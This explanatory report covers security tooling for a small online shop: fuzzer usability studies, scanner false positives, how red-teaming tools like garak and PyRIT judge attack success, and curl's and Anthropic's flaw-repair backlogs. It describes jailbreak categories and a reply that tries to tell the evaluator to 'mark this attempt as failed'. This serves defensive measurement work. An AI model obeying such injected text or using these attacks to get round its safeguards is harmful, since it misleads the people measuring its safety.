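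A common way to reduce the model bill is to have an expensive model plan and a cheap one carry out the steps. If the expensive model handles a fraction *f* of the text and costs *r* times as much as the cheap one, the bill is *f* + (1 − *f*)/*r* times the cost of using the expensive model alone. When *r* is 5, the bill halves if the expensive model handles 37.5% of the text (0.375 + 0.625/5 = 0.5). The saving disappears if the system sends every failed step to the expensive model for another try.

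For some tools, time limits matter more than the choice of model because a few runs can go on almost indefinitely. *Agentic Security* derives a formula for the best limit, assuming that running times follow a Pareto distribution. The chance that a run lasts longer than *t* minutes is then (*m*/*t*)^*α*, where *m* is the shortest possible running time and a smaller *α* means more long runs. If *α* is 1 or less, the average running time without a limit is infinite.

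After *t* minutes, the chance that the tool will finish in the next minute is about *α*/*t*, which falls as the user waits. If a finished run is worth *v* and each minute costs *c*, waiting another minute is worthwhile as long as *αv*/*t* is greater than *c*, so the user should stop at *t* = *αv*/*c*. If a finished run is worth $30 to the shop, each minute costs 50 cents, and *α* is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 × 30/0.5, or 30 minutes, which is also the limit Inspectra sets for sqlmap.

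A newcomer won't know *α*, and has to guess it or estimate it from earlier runs. According to the same model, a limit that is too long wastes much less time than one that is too short, so it makes sense to round up. Each tool also needs an overall limit for the session, because ten 30-minute calls take five hours. *Agentic Security* recommends reserving 5–10% of the session's time for writing the report, which should list the tests that ran out of time so that the developer doesn't mistake an unfinished scan for a clean one.

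### Watching newcomers use fuzzers and scanners

The friction index records the experience of one team of specialists. The best evidence about ordinary users comes from experiments in which researchers gave security tools to people with little or no experience using them and watched what happened.

*A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2021) compared a static scanner with a fuzzer, using 32 master's students in computer science and six people who play competitive hacking games. Most participants ran the static scanner without much trouble but had severe problems getting libFuzzer to run.

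A static scanner needs only the code, but libFuzzer, which is part of the LLVM compiler project, needs more setup. According to LLVM's documentation, the user first has to write a fuzz target, a small function that takes a string of arbitrary bytes and feeds it to the code under test. For the shop's photo program, the function would pass the bytes to the code that opens images. The user then has to build everything with a matching version of the Clang compiler. Someone who has never written a fuzz target has to understand both the fuzzer and the code before seeing any results.

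*A Usability Evaluation of AFL and libFuzzer with CS Students* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2023) describes an experiment in which 47 students had up to 20 hours each to work through a series of tasks with the two fuzzers. Only 17 (36%) finished all the tasks, and even they found some steps complex and confusing. AFL did better than libFuzzer overall, though each had strengths and weaknesses. Few working developers would spend 20 hours on a tool that hadn't yet given them a useful result, so the success rate in ordinary use could well be lower.

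Students may be poor stand-ins for professionals, but Plöger (2024), in *On the Usability of Coverage-Based Fuzzing of C/C++ Programs*, repeated the experiment with freelance developers, and the results supported the earlier ones. Another experiment found no evidence of a practical difference between people who fuzzed their own code and people who fuzzed somebody else's. Having written the code should be an advantage, so if it wasn't, the fuzzer itself was probably the main obstacle.

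People who build fuzzers for research and then move on are partly to blame. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) tested 35 fuzzers and found worse problems than expected, including serious programming errors and results that could not be reproduced, in some cases with fuzzers that had appeared at leading conferences. Upkeep is a problem even for established tools. libFuzzer's original developers have moved to another project, and LLVM promises only to fix important bugs.

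These difficulties may help explain why fuzzing is still much less common than its successes would suggest. *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows* (Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of software practitioners in which only 20% used fuzzing in their work.

The students did their work before coding agents became good at this kind of task. An agent can now write a fuzz target and fix many build errors, so a newcomer today would probably get further. However, an agent can still fail to build the software, as the preparation of the CyberGym-E2E benchmark showed.

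### Why people give up on tools that run

Static scanners are a useful comparison because they are fairly easy to start. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) examined 230 papers and kept the 89 that dealt with the scanners' actual use. More than two-thirds of the 89 mentioned false positives as a recurring problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned hard-to-read output, the next most common complaint. Slow set-up was a less common complaint, mentioned about as often as the effort of fixing flaws by hand.

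Many of the papers describe a similar pattern. A team chooses a scanner, adapts it to its own systems and then finds that it needs regular attention. Developers spend hours on false warnings, lose trust in the scanner and gradually stop using it. The scanner may still be running by then, so a manager who counts installed tools would not notice the problem.

Some complaints have simple remedies. Many scanners write their results as long files, sometimes thousands of lines, in formats meant for other programs. Using a short program to turn these into readable messages has led developers to pay more attention. False positives take longer to deal with, because somebody has to check each warning and add the wrong ones to a list that the scanner will ignore. The scanner becomes more useful the longer the team maintains it, but this is hard for a small team because most of the checking comes at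 the beginning, when the team has the least reason to trust the results. Updating the scanner can also change the findings considerably, even when the code is the same.

Wadhams and colleagues counted how many papers mention each problem, not how many developers have it or how badly. Researchers like to study false positives, so these may be over-represented. The count also leaves out people who gave up during installation and so never appeared in a study of use. Set-up may therefore be a bigger barrier than its place in the list suggests.

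### Whether one-command set-up is enough

Makers of these tools often advertise how quickly a user can start. Microsoft's website for PyRIT, for example, offered a ready-made environment with "No Python setup needed". The libFuzzer experiments show why a quick start matters, since many participants never got as far as judging the results.

Several of the tools in the friction index already start with a single command but still cause trouble. Gitleaks is one of the easiest to run, but it produces enough false positives that users need an ignore list from the first day. Semgrep's default rules also produce many unhelpful warnings. Prowler's command works only after an administrator has granted access. Nmap runs whether or not the user has any right to scan the target, so quick set-up can make matters worse by removing a pause in which the user might have thought about permission.

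When a tool runs with no configuration, its makers have chosen the attacker, the prompts and the evaluator. Those choices may not test what the shop is most worried about, and the evaluator can be wrong. A developer can still do a default run first to check that the connection works, as long as nobody treats the result as a judgment of the shop's security.

A better trial takes perhaps a day or two. Rubinlake suggests choosing one application that has a separate copy for testing, setting specific goals such as extracting data through the assistant's tools, and comparing the findings with those from manual testing and from garak. It would call the trial a success if PyRIT found new flaws that someone could reproduce, produced a manageable number of false positives and had a known cost per run. A team with no manual tester can't make the first comparison, but it can plant a flaw and see whether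 the tool finds it. In a test copy of the site, the shop's developer could remove the check on who owns an order, log in as the first test customer and run the tool. If it doesn't find the second customer's order, a clean report on the real site means very little.

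## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Suppose the developer plants that flaw and the shop's assistant reveals the second customer's order. The tool will report the leak only if its evaluator detects it. Because the order contains an invented address, the evaluator only has to search for that exact string. Most attacks leave no such marker, so the evaluator has to judge from the wording of a reply whether the attack succeeded.

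### Text matching and evaluator models

The older of the two main kinds of evaluator searches the reply for fixed words or patterns. Depending on the attack, it counts a success when the reply contains a certain string, such as a password, or when it contains no refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". Text matching takes very little compute and always returns the same result for the same reply. According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), Microsoft's PyRIT began by checking for a password or for the word "Sorry".

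The other kind is a second language model, which reads the attack and the reply and judges them against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. It can take context into account, but each verdict requires a model call and may vary from run to run. When PyRIT switched to evaluator models, its developers noticed new mistakes. The evaluators sometimes counted off-topic replies as harmful and could miss harmful answers that came with disclaimers or polite wording. PyRIT's conversational attacks end as soon as the evaluator reports success, so a false positive can stop the tool before it finds a real leak.

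An evaluator model reads the target's reply, which may contain an instruction such as "mark this attempt as failed". *Agentic Security* advises passing the reply to the evaluator as clearly marked data, never as part of its instructions.

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues were the first to measure how often such evaluators err across several tools. They labelled more than a thousand replies by hand and found an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. One text-matching evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it counted an attack as failed even though the model had said it was willing to write unethical content. An evaluator model also missed a successful attack when a target gave two answers, a refusal and then the forbidden instructions, because it treated any refusal as a failed attack. The tools have changed a lot since then, but later studies found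 similar mistakes.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. For *n* attempts,

ASR = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₙ) / *n*

where *E*ᵢ is 1 if the evaluator counts attempt *i* as a success and 0 if it doesn't. The rate therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the target, and a different evaluator can change it even if every attack and reply stays the same.

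Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's success rate can vary with the evaluator in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older open models from Meta, adding computed strings of odd characters meant to stop a model from refusing. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies. By those labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. Eight evaluators, given the same replies, produced rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

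All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the replies and accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes that the researcher had labelled.

Two automated evaluators gave opposite results for which model was more vulnerable to attack. The HarmBench classifier, which was trained to judge whether attacks succeed, gave Llama 2 a higher attack success rate than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), partly because it missed 14 fake-news and fake-review answers from Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation filter gave Llama 3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%), mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Human labels showed little difference between the models.

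Some of these disagreements are errors, but others come from different definitions of success. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The model had arguably complied with the request, but nobody would have believed the story. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

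The attack success rate also depends on the scoring threshold. When an evaluator model rated replies from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the toolkit's default threshold is 0.3, which is low enough to include partial compliance. Raising the threshold lowers the measured rate without making the target any safer.

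### Replacing garak's evaluators

Most of garak's built-in evaluators (82%) work by matching text. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models, collecting about 23,000 replies. They judged each reply twice, once with garak's default evaluator and once with an evaluator model, Grok-4.1, using a general rubric. The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

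Because disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, check every reply in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Its verdicts matched those of the default evaluators 72% of the time and those of Grok-4.1 89% of the time. The table shows some of the categories, including the four in which garak's own evaluator did better.

| Category | What the attack tries to get | Default evaluator | Evaluator model |
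|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Agreement with a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| DAN | Forbidden answers through role-play | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Topic | Opinions on controversial subjects | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| ANSI Escape | Codes that control a text terminal | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | Strings that set off antivirus or spam filters | 100.0% | 97.8% |
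| TAP | Forbidden answers, using prompts from Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | Text memorised in training | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The difference for ANSI Escape is negligible. Text matching has an advantage for AV Spam Scanning and Leak Replay, since success means that the reply contains a particular piece of text. Neither evaluator did well on Topic, where it is unclear what counts as success. Erez and colleagues suggest rewriting or dropping such attacks, because a better evaluator would not make their goals any clearer.

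The accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right. Both GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 are language models, so they may make the same mistakes, which would inflate Grok-4.1's 89%. To check GPT-5.2, the paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of the labels. It wrongly counted ten replies as successes and missed four successes. If it is wrong about 7% of all replies, Grok-4.1's true accuracy is at least 82% and that of the default evaluators is at most 79%. Grok-4.1 would still be ahead, but possibly by much less than 17 points. One person's labels on 200 replies don't allow a more precise estimate.

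Using the evaluator model for all 22 categories added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, but most of the improvement in accuracy cost much less. Replacing the few worst evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for 15 cents, and replacing the next group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66 in total. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements, then fell slightly as the evaluator model took over categories that text matching handled better. A developer can't rank the evaluators without reference labels, but can start by replacing the ones that did worst here, as long as garak hasn't changed them since.

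### Choosing the evaluator model

Which model a tool uses can matter as much as whether it uses a model or text matching. Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) uses fixed rules to recognise outdated or vulnerable software. Its developers, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), say in *Securing the AI Agent* that such rules produce almost no false positives on the flaws they cover. But fixed rules cannot tell whether a skill, an add-on package that gives an AI agent new abilities, has a hidden malicious purpose, so the scanner uses a language model to check.

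Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* reports that the scanner wrongly flags between 1.20% and 18.67% of harmless skills, depending on the model. A team using the worst model would waste time on nearly one harmless skill in five. The sample is probably small, since the two percentages match 2 and 31 false positives out of the 166 harmless cases in the test set for Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*. DeepSeek v4 Flash tops that leaderboard despite a false-positive rate of 6.63%, because the ranking also rewards catching malicious skills. These figures are for harmful add-ons and don't directly measure errors in judging jailbreaks, but a developer who changes the model behind any evaluator should expect a different number of false positives.

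### When real successes are rare

An evaluator that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports if few attacks work. *Agentic Security* describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks. The team read the replies and found that most were refusals that repeated the forbidden phrase.

If 50 of 1,000 attack attempts succeed, an evaluator that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures will report 45 real successes (0.9 × 50) and 285 false ones (0.3 × 950), or 330 in all. Its precision, the share of reported successes that are real, is 45/330, or about 0.14. The measured attack success rate is 33%, although the true rate is 5%.

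Precision depends on the target as well as the evaluator. If 500 of the attempts had succeeded, the same evaluator would have reported 450 real successes and 150 false ones, a precision of 0.75. If none had succeeded, it would still have reported 300 successes, all false. So as developers make an application safer, a larger share of the tool's reports will be wrong, and the reported attack success rate can't fall below the evaluator's false-positive rate, here 30%.

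One remedy is to pass the 330 reported successes to a second evaluator. Suppose it approves 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first evaluator's, about 38 real and 29 false successes remain, and precision rises to about 0.57. This takes only 330 more model calls, but it discards about seven real successes.

The gain disappears if both evaluators make the same mistakes. Two evaluators built on the same model may both mark a refusal as a successful attack because it quotes a forbidden phrase, even if their instructions differ. In the table, the second evaluator is assumed to approve 85% of the real successes in every case, and only the number of the first evaluator's false positives that it repeats varies.

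| Stage | Real successes reported | False successes reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator alone | 45 | 285 | 0.14 |
| Second evaluator, independent mistakes | 38 | 29 | 0.57 |
| Second evaluator repeats half of the first's false positives | 38 | 157 | 0.20 |
| Second evaluator repeats all of them | 38 | 285 | 0.12 |

If two evaluators share half their mistakes, most of the benefit of using both is lost. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second evaluator of a different kind, such as a model from another company or a fixed check on something other than the reply. For the shop, a fixed check could search outgoing e-mail for the planted address. Adding more evaluators of the same general kind may help little. When Erez and colleagues let three models vote, the majority verdict was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three alone.

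The error rates in this calculation are assumed, not measured. When *Agentic Security* came out in August 2026, its team had not yet built a second evaluator into its scanner. A true success rate of 5% is realistic, since Wan and colleagues found a rate close to that by hand. The 30% looks pessimistic for some evaluators. In their data, matching refusal phrases caught 41 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 27 other replies, a precision of 0.60. OpenAI's moderation filter, which was not designed for this purpose, caught 13 and wrongly flagged 45, a precision of 0.22. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.82 but missed 21 of the 48.

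There is better evidence that a chain of checks can detect malicious skills. *SkillSieve* (2026) tested a three-stage scanner on 390 skills, 55 of them malicious. Precision rose from 0.34 after the first stage to 0.66 after the second and 0.91 after the third. The first two stages caught every malicious skill, but the third caught only 94.5%.

The accuracy figures that tool makers publish can be high even when precision is low. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on 330 replies. Humans had labeled 73 of the replies as successful jailbreaks. The evaluator from JailbreakBench, a public test set, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. An evaluator that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time.

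The best evaluators in that test broke the decision into parts. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was right 95.2% of the time and wrongly counted 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second. JADES also came first on a second set of replies, but the team that built it had created that set, so the result on the 330 is stronger evidence. A developer writing a rubric can likewise ask several narrow questions, such as whether the reply contains an address and whether that address belongs to the logged-in customer.

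### Attempts that the evaluator can't score

Sometimes an evaluator can't reach a verdict. The connection may fail, the company that hosts the target may block the reply, or the evaluator model may answer in a form that the tool can't read. *Agentic Security* reports that PyRIT recorded such attempts as failed attacks, which makes the target look safer than it is. The error probably affects the most harmful replies most, since a filter is most likely to block or cut off a reply when the attack is working.

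Leaving these attempts out of the total may do little to correct the attack success rate. Suppose that, in the same 1,000 attempts with 50 real successes, the evaluator can't score 20 of the successes and 95 of the failures but scores the rest correctly. Counting all 115 as failures gives a rate of 3.0%. Leaving them out gives 30/885, or 3.4%, which is still below the true 5% because 40% of the successes are missing but only 10% of the failures. If the tool reports the 115 separately, the developer can see that the rate is between 3.0% and 14.5%.

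garak's *Reporting* says that the program excludes unscorable replies from the total but prints their number, so a group of attacks with no usable replies appears as 0/0 instead of a zero that could be mistaken for a good result. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* counts an unreadable answer from the model under test as wrong, but if the evaluator model gives an unreadable verdict, Inspect leaves the case out and counts it separately.

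PyRIT now classifies each attack as a success, a failure, undetermined or an error. DefectDojo, a program that collects results from many security tools, imports undetermined attacks with low severity to signal that somebody should read the conversation. It doesn't import failures, so an attack that PyRIT wrongly records as a failure never reaches the person doing triage.

According to Microsoft, PyRIT's refusal evaluator counts a completely blocked reply as a refusal without using a model to judge it. That makes sense if the filter that blocked the reply also protects the real application. If the filter exists only on the developer's test account, the block doesn't show how the application would behave for customers.

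### Comparing two scores

A team often wants to know whether a change made its application safer, or which of two models to buy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from the same evaluator. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = *c* × *a* + *w* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate, *c* is the share of real successes the evaluator catches, and *w* is the share of failures it wrongly flags. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. But its mistakes differ. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the first system, the measured rate is 0.46. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the rate is 0.60. The second system looks clearly worse, though there is no difference between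 them.

Claude 2.1 had a harmless way of responding that two evaluators often mistook for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The shop could have a similar problem if the developer tells the assistant to decline in friendlier language. An evaluator that looks for standard refusal phrases would no longer find them, and the attack success rate would rise even if the assistant leaked nothing.

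Success rates are also comparable only if each attack gets the same number of tries. Some researchers count an attack as successful if any of several tries works, while others allow only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had up to 392 replies to choose from and the older one had only one.

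garak gives the ordinary success rate alongside hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works. Both figures are useful if the report labels them clearly, because an attacker can retry. If every prompt succeeds on one try in five, the ordinary rate is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. False positives build up in the same way. If an evaluator wrongly marks 30% of failed attacks as successes, independently on each try, a perfectly safe target would appear to fail at least once in five tries on 83% of prompts.

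### What a developer can conclude from a score

If someone has read and reproduced a reported success, the flaw exists, whatever the attack success rate. If the shop's assistant reveals a stranger's order even once in 1,000 attempts, it needs fixing. The rate mainly measures how hard the flaw is to trigger with those particular attacks.

Before relying on the attack success rate, the developer should find out how often the evaluator is wrong. garak publishes precision figures for some of its evaluators but has not tested them all, according to its *Detector Quality Metrics*. For an untested evaluator, garak calculates the range it prints around the rate as if every verdict were right. Microsoft lets PyRIT users test their own evaluators on several hundred replies that people have labelled. Those replies cover general harms, so the shop's developer would learn more from labelling perhaps fifty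 of the assistant's own replies, including a few deliberate leaks.

Missed successes are harder to find. In the example with 330 reports, the evaluator also recorded 670 failures, five of which were successes. A developer who read 60 of the 670 at random would find none of the five about 63% of the time. A text search for the planted address can check all 670, though it would miss a leak that the assistant paraphrased or encoded.

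Two scores from the same application are comparable if the attacks, the number of tries, the evaluator, its rubric and its threshold stayed the same, and the evaluator makes the same kinds of mistakes on the old and new replies. If the team has changed the evaluator, it can use the new one to rescore the saved replies from the earlier test.

A real attacker's chance of getting in can also be higher than the attack success rate, because an attacker can choose better attacks and keep trying. Even if a perfect evaluator finds no successes in 300 independent attempts, the true rate could still be just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 similar attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

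## From a reported flaw to a repaired one

Reproducing an attack shows a developer that a flaw is real, but customers stay at risk until somebody repairs it. If the flaw is in the shop's own code, one person may repair it in an afternoon. If it is in the open-source program that resizes customers' photos, the program's maintainer first triages the report, which means checking that the flaw is real, rating how serious it is and discarding duplicates. The maintainer then writes and tests a fix and releases a new version, which the shop has to install. Reports can pile up before any of these steps, and the slowest step limits how many flaws get through all of them.

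### Why a faster search can lengthen the queue

Suppose the maintainer can deal with five reports a week. If scanners send four, no queue forms. If they send eight, three are left over each week, and after a year 156 are waiting. If faster scanners send sixteen, no more flaws get repaired, and the queue grows by eleven a week. A faster search might still help if it finds worse flaws, because the maintainer can repair those first, but somebody has to read the reports to identify them.

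Wrong reports take up the same person's time. Say a maintainer has *H* hours a week, needs *v* hours to check a report and *f* hours to repair a real flaw, and the reports have a precision of *p*. Finding one real flaw takes 1/*p* checks on average, so

repairs per week = *H* / (*v*/*p* + *f*)

In an invented example, a maintainer has 20 hours a week and spends two hours checking each report and six repairing each real flaw. The maintainer repairs 2.5 flaws a week when every report is real, 2.0 when half are, and about 0.8 when one in ten is. Some maintainers have seen both extremes within a year. A more accurate scanner helps a great deal when nearly all reports are wrong, but hardly at all when nearly all are right. In the second case, only more hours or quicker repairs will shorten the queue.

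### Anthropic's count

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and what happened to them. The table compares the count for 2 November 2026 with the 22 May count from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
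| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, patching them all would take nearly four years, even if no more reports came in.

The actual situation is probably somewhat better, because maintainers have had little time to work on the latest reports, some reports are wrong, and Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch. The share of reported flaws with a patch also doubled, from 6% to 12%.

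Review is slow too. Six outside security firms reproduce the candidate flaws, rate them and write the reports, and by November they had not yet looked at about 31,600 candidates. Anthropic has partly got round this delay by sending 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that review, including to maintainers who asked for them. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner, but they also have to check them, which adds work to what was already the slower step.

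The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. Maintainers would probably confirm a smaller share, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach that code.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average. In August Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, and TNW (2026) lists patching among the fund's purposes. The credits presumably pay for model use, so they should help most with flaws that a model can repair, and much less with the time maintainers spend reviewing the repairs.

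### OSS Scanner

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the findings straight to their maintainers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), Anthropic explained the launch by saying that its models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and people had checked only about 6,000. The service was inspired by Google's OSS-Fuzz, but its findings come from language models, including Claude Mythos. In its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, Anthropic warns that the findings will be "fully model-generated, without human review or triage".

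A project's core maintainers apply by submitting a configuration file to the service's public repository. The file describes the project and comes with an isolated test environment that has no internet access. Anthropic decides case by case and looks for established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. Infobae reports that 116 applications had come in by the time of the announcement.

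Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* describes what accepted projects get. After a first scan, maintainers receive a bundle of reports by e-mail. Each report explains a flaw and gives steps to reproduce it and, where possible, a fix. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. The usual 90-day deadline for disclosure doesn't apply to unchecked findings, though it may start if Anthropic later validates one. A project can pause the reports or leave.

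Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. This condition is sensible, because extra reports would only lengthen the queue of a team that is already behind. But it also makes the service least useful to the volunteer projects with the longest queues.

Before the launch, penetration testers assessed 97 high- or critical-severity findings that an early version had made in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for coordinated disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. These are Anthropic's own figures, from a sample of about two serious findings per project. Anthropic also admits that reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

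Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports had been appalling about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including unreviewed output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. Reports with a working exploit were especially useful because an engineer could verify them immediately. The curl project has had a more mixed experience.

### How curl went from worthless reports to too many good ones

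curl is a program and library for transferring data over the Internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations and a small team of maintainers. From April 2019 it paid people who reported flaws. By 2025 the money was attracting reporters who submitted whatever a language model had written. In one week of December 2025, the project received twelve reports through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to a weekly letter by Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer.

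The Linux news site LWN, in its account of a talk, describes several remedies Stenberg had tried. A form that made reporters declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Finally Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that payments would stop on 31 January. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that AI agents were also flooding other maintainers' inboxes with reports that lacked detail or described no real error.

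Reports to curl dropped substantially once the money had gone, but a new wave of good ones began in about March. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, gave the period its name. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*. Each report needed checking, and each confirmed flaw also needed a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, a public advisory and correspondence with the reporter. This work took up nearly all of Stenberg's working days, and the backlog grew whenever the team fell behind. The better reports had solved the problem of wasted checking, but the project had too few people to do the repairs.

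Most of the good reports still didn't describe security flaws. In one April week Stenberg counted seven reports, and the team confirmed one. Many of the others were ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. The first Mythos scan of curl, in May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which the team reduced to one, of low severity, after several hours of work. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was a plain bug. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, but that AI tools find flaws much better than older code analysers. Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl.

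One confirmed vulnerability out of five findings is a far lower rate than the 85 out of 97 in Anthropic's test of OSS Scanner. But five findings are too few for a firm comparison, and curl's maintainers judged them, whereas outside testers judged the 97. curl is also one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, so a typical project would probably have more serious flaws left to find.

A bug can keep taking up developers' time after it is fixed. Someone reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot, which is an invalid name on the ordinary Internet. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to list it as a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE list, and the curl team had to explain its reasons in February, May and June before MITRE agreed with it.

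In July 2026 the project accepted no vulnerability reports. The maintainers rested and went back to reviewing new features. Companies with paid support contracts still got help during the break, but no new companies signed up. Stenberg (2026) took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried, though some may not have noticed the break.

On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using OSS Scanner before its public launch, reported the first high-severity flaw in curl since October 2023. A malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released and, under conditions very hard to meet in practice, run its own code on the victim's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six. The repaired version still came out 29 days after the report, on 14 October. Stenberg explains that the team didn't want to create new problems by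 rushing. The same release fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker. More than 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess these reports and check the fixes, which the team hopes will spread the work. But attackers can also read about a minor flaw before users have the repaired version. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it.

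People who report flaws can take over some of the maintainers' work. Stenberg recommends that a report open with a short explanation written by a person, followed by a script that reproduces the flaw, a proposed patch and the earliest affected version. The script lets the maintainer check the flaw faster, and the patch speeds up the repair. If they halved both times in the earlier example, the maintainer would repair twice as many flaws in the same 20 hours. The shop's developer should therefore prepare all of this before sending a scanner's finding to the photo program's maintainer.

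### Getting the fix onto users' machines

In its figures, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but many users may still be running the old version. Apple, for example, has included curl in its desktop operating system for 25 years, but never a very recent version.

Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power infrastructure company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder. The company asked the curl team to update it. The team couldn't, because thousands of Windows applications install their own builds of the library, and replacing one with the wrong build would probably crash the application using it. The company had to find out which application had installed the file and get an update from its developer.

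The shop could have the same problem. Its developer may install the new version of the photo program and still have an old copy inside some other package. To repair the shop, the developer has to find every old copy and, for some of them, wait for another company to release an update.

### When and where developers see a report

Facebook learned from Infer, its static scanner, how much timing matters. An early version ran overnight and produced lists of real bugs, but developers ignored them. *Continuous Reasoning*, a summary of a Facebook paper, gives two reasons: developers didn't want to return to code they had finished the week before, and it was hard to work out who should fix what.

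Facebook then ran Infer on each code change submitted for review and posted the results as comments on the code. In one comparison, developers fixed about 70% of the problems they saw this way and none of those on a separate list outside their normal work. When Facebook released Infer as open source, it reported a recent fix rate of about 80%.

Developers can also get too many review comments. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), a single code change can set off hundreds of messages from tests and scanners, and an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting. Google limits the noise by requiring that fewer than 10% of a check's warnings in code review be "effective false positives", meaning warnings that developers see but don't act on. This is a stricter test than precision, because a correct warning that nobody acts on counts against the tool.

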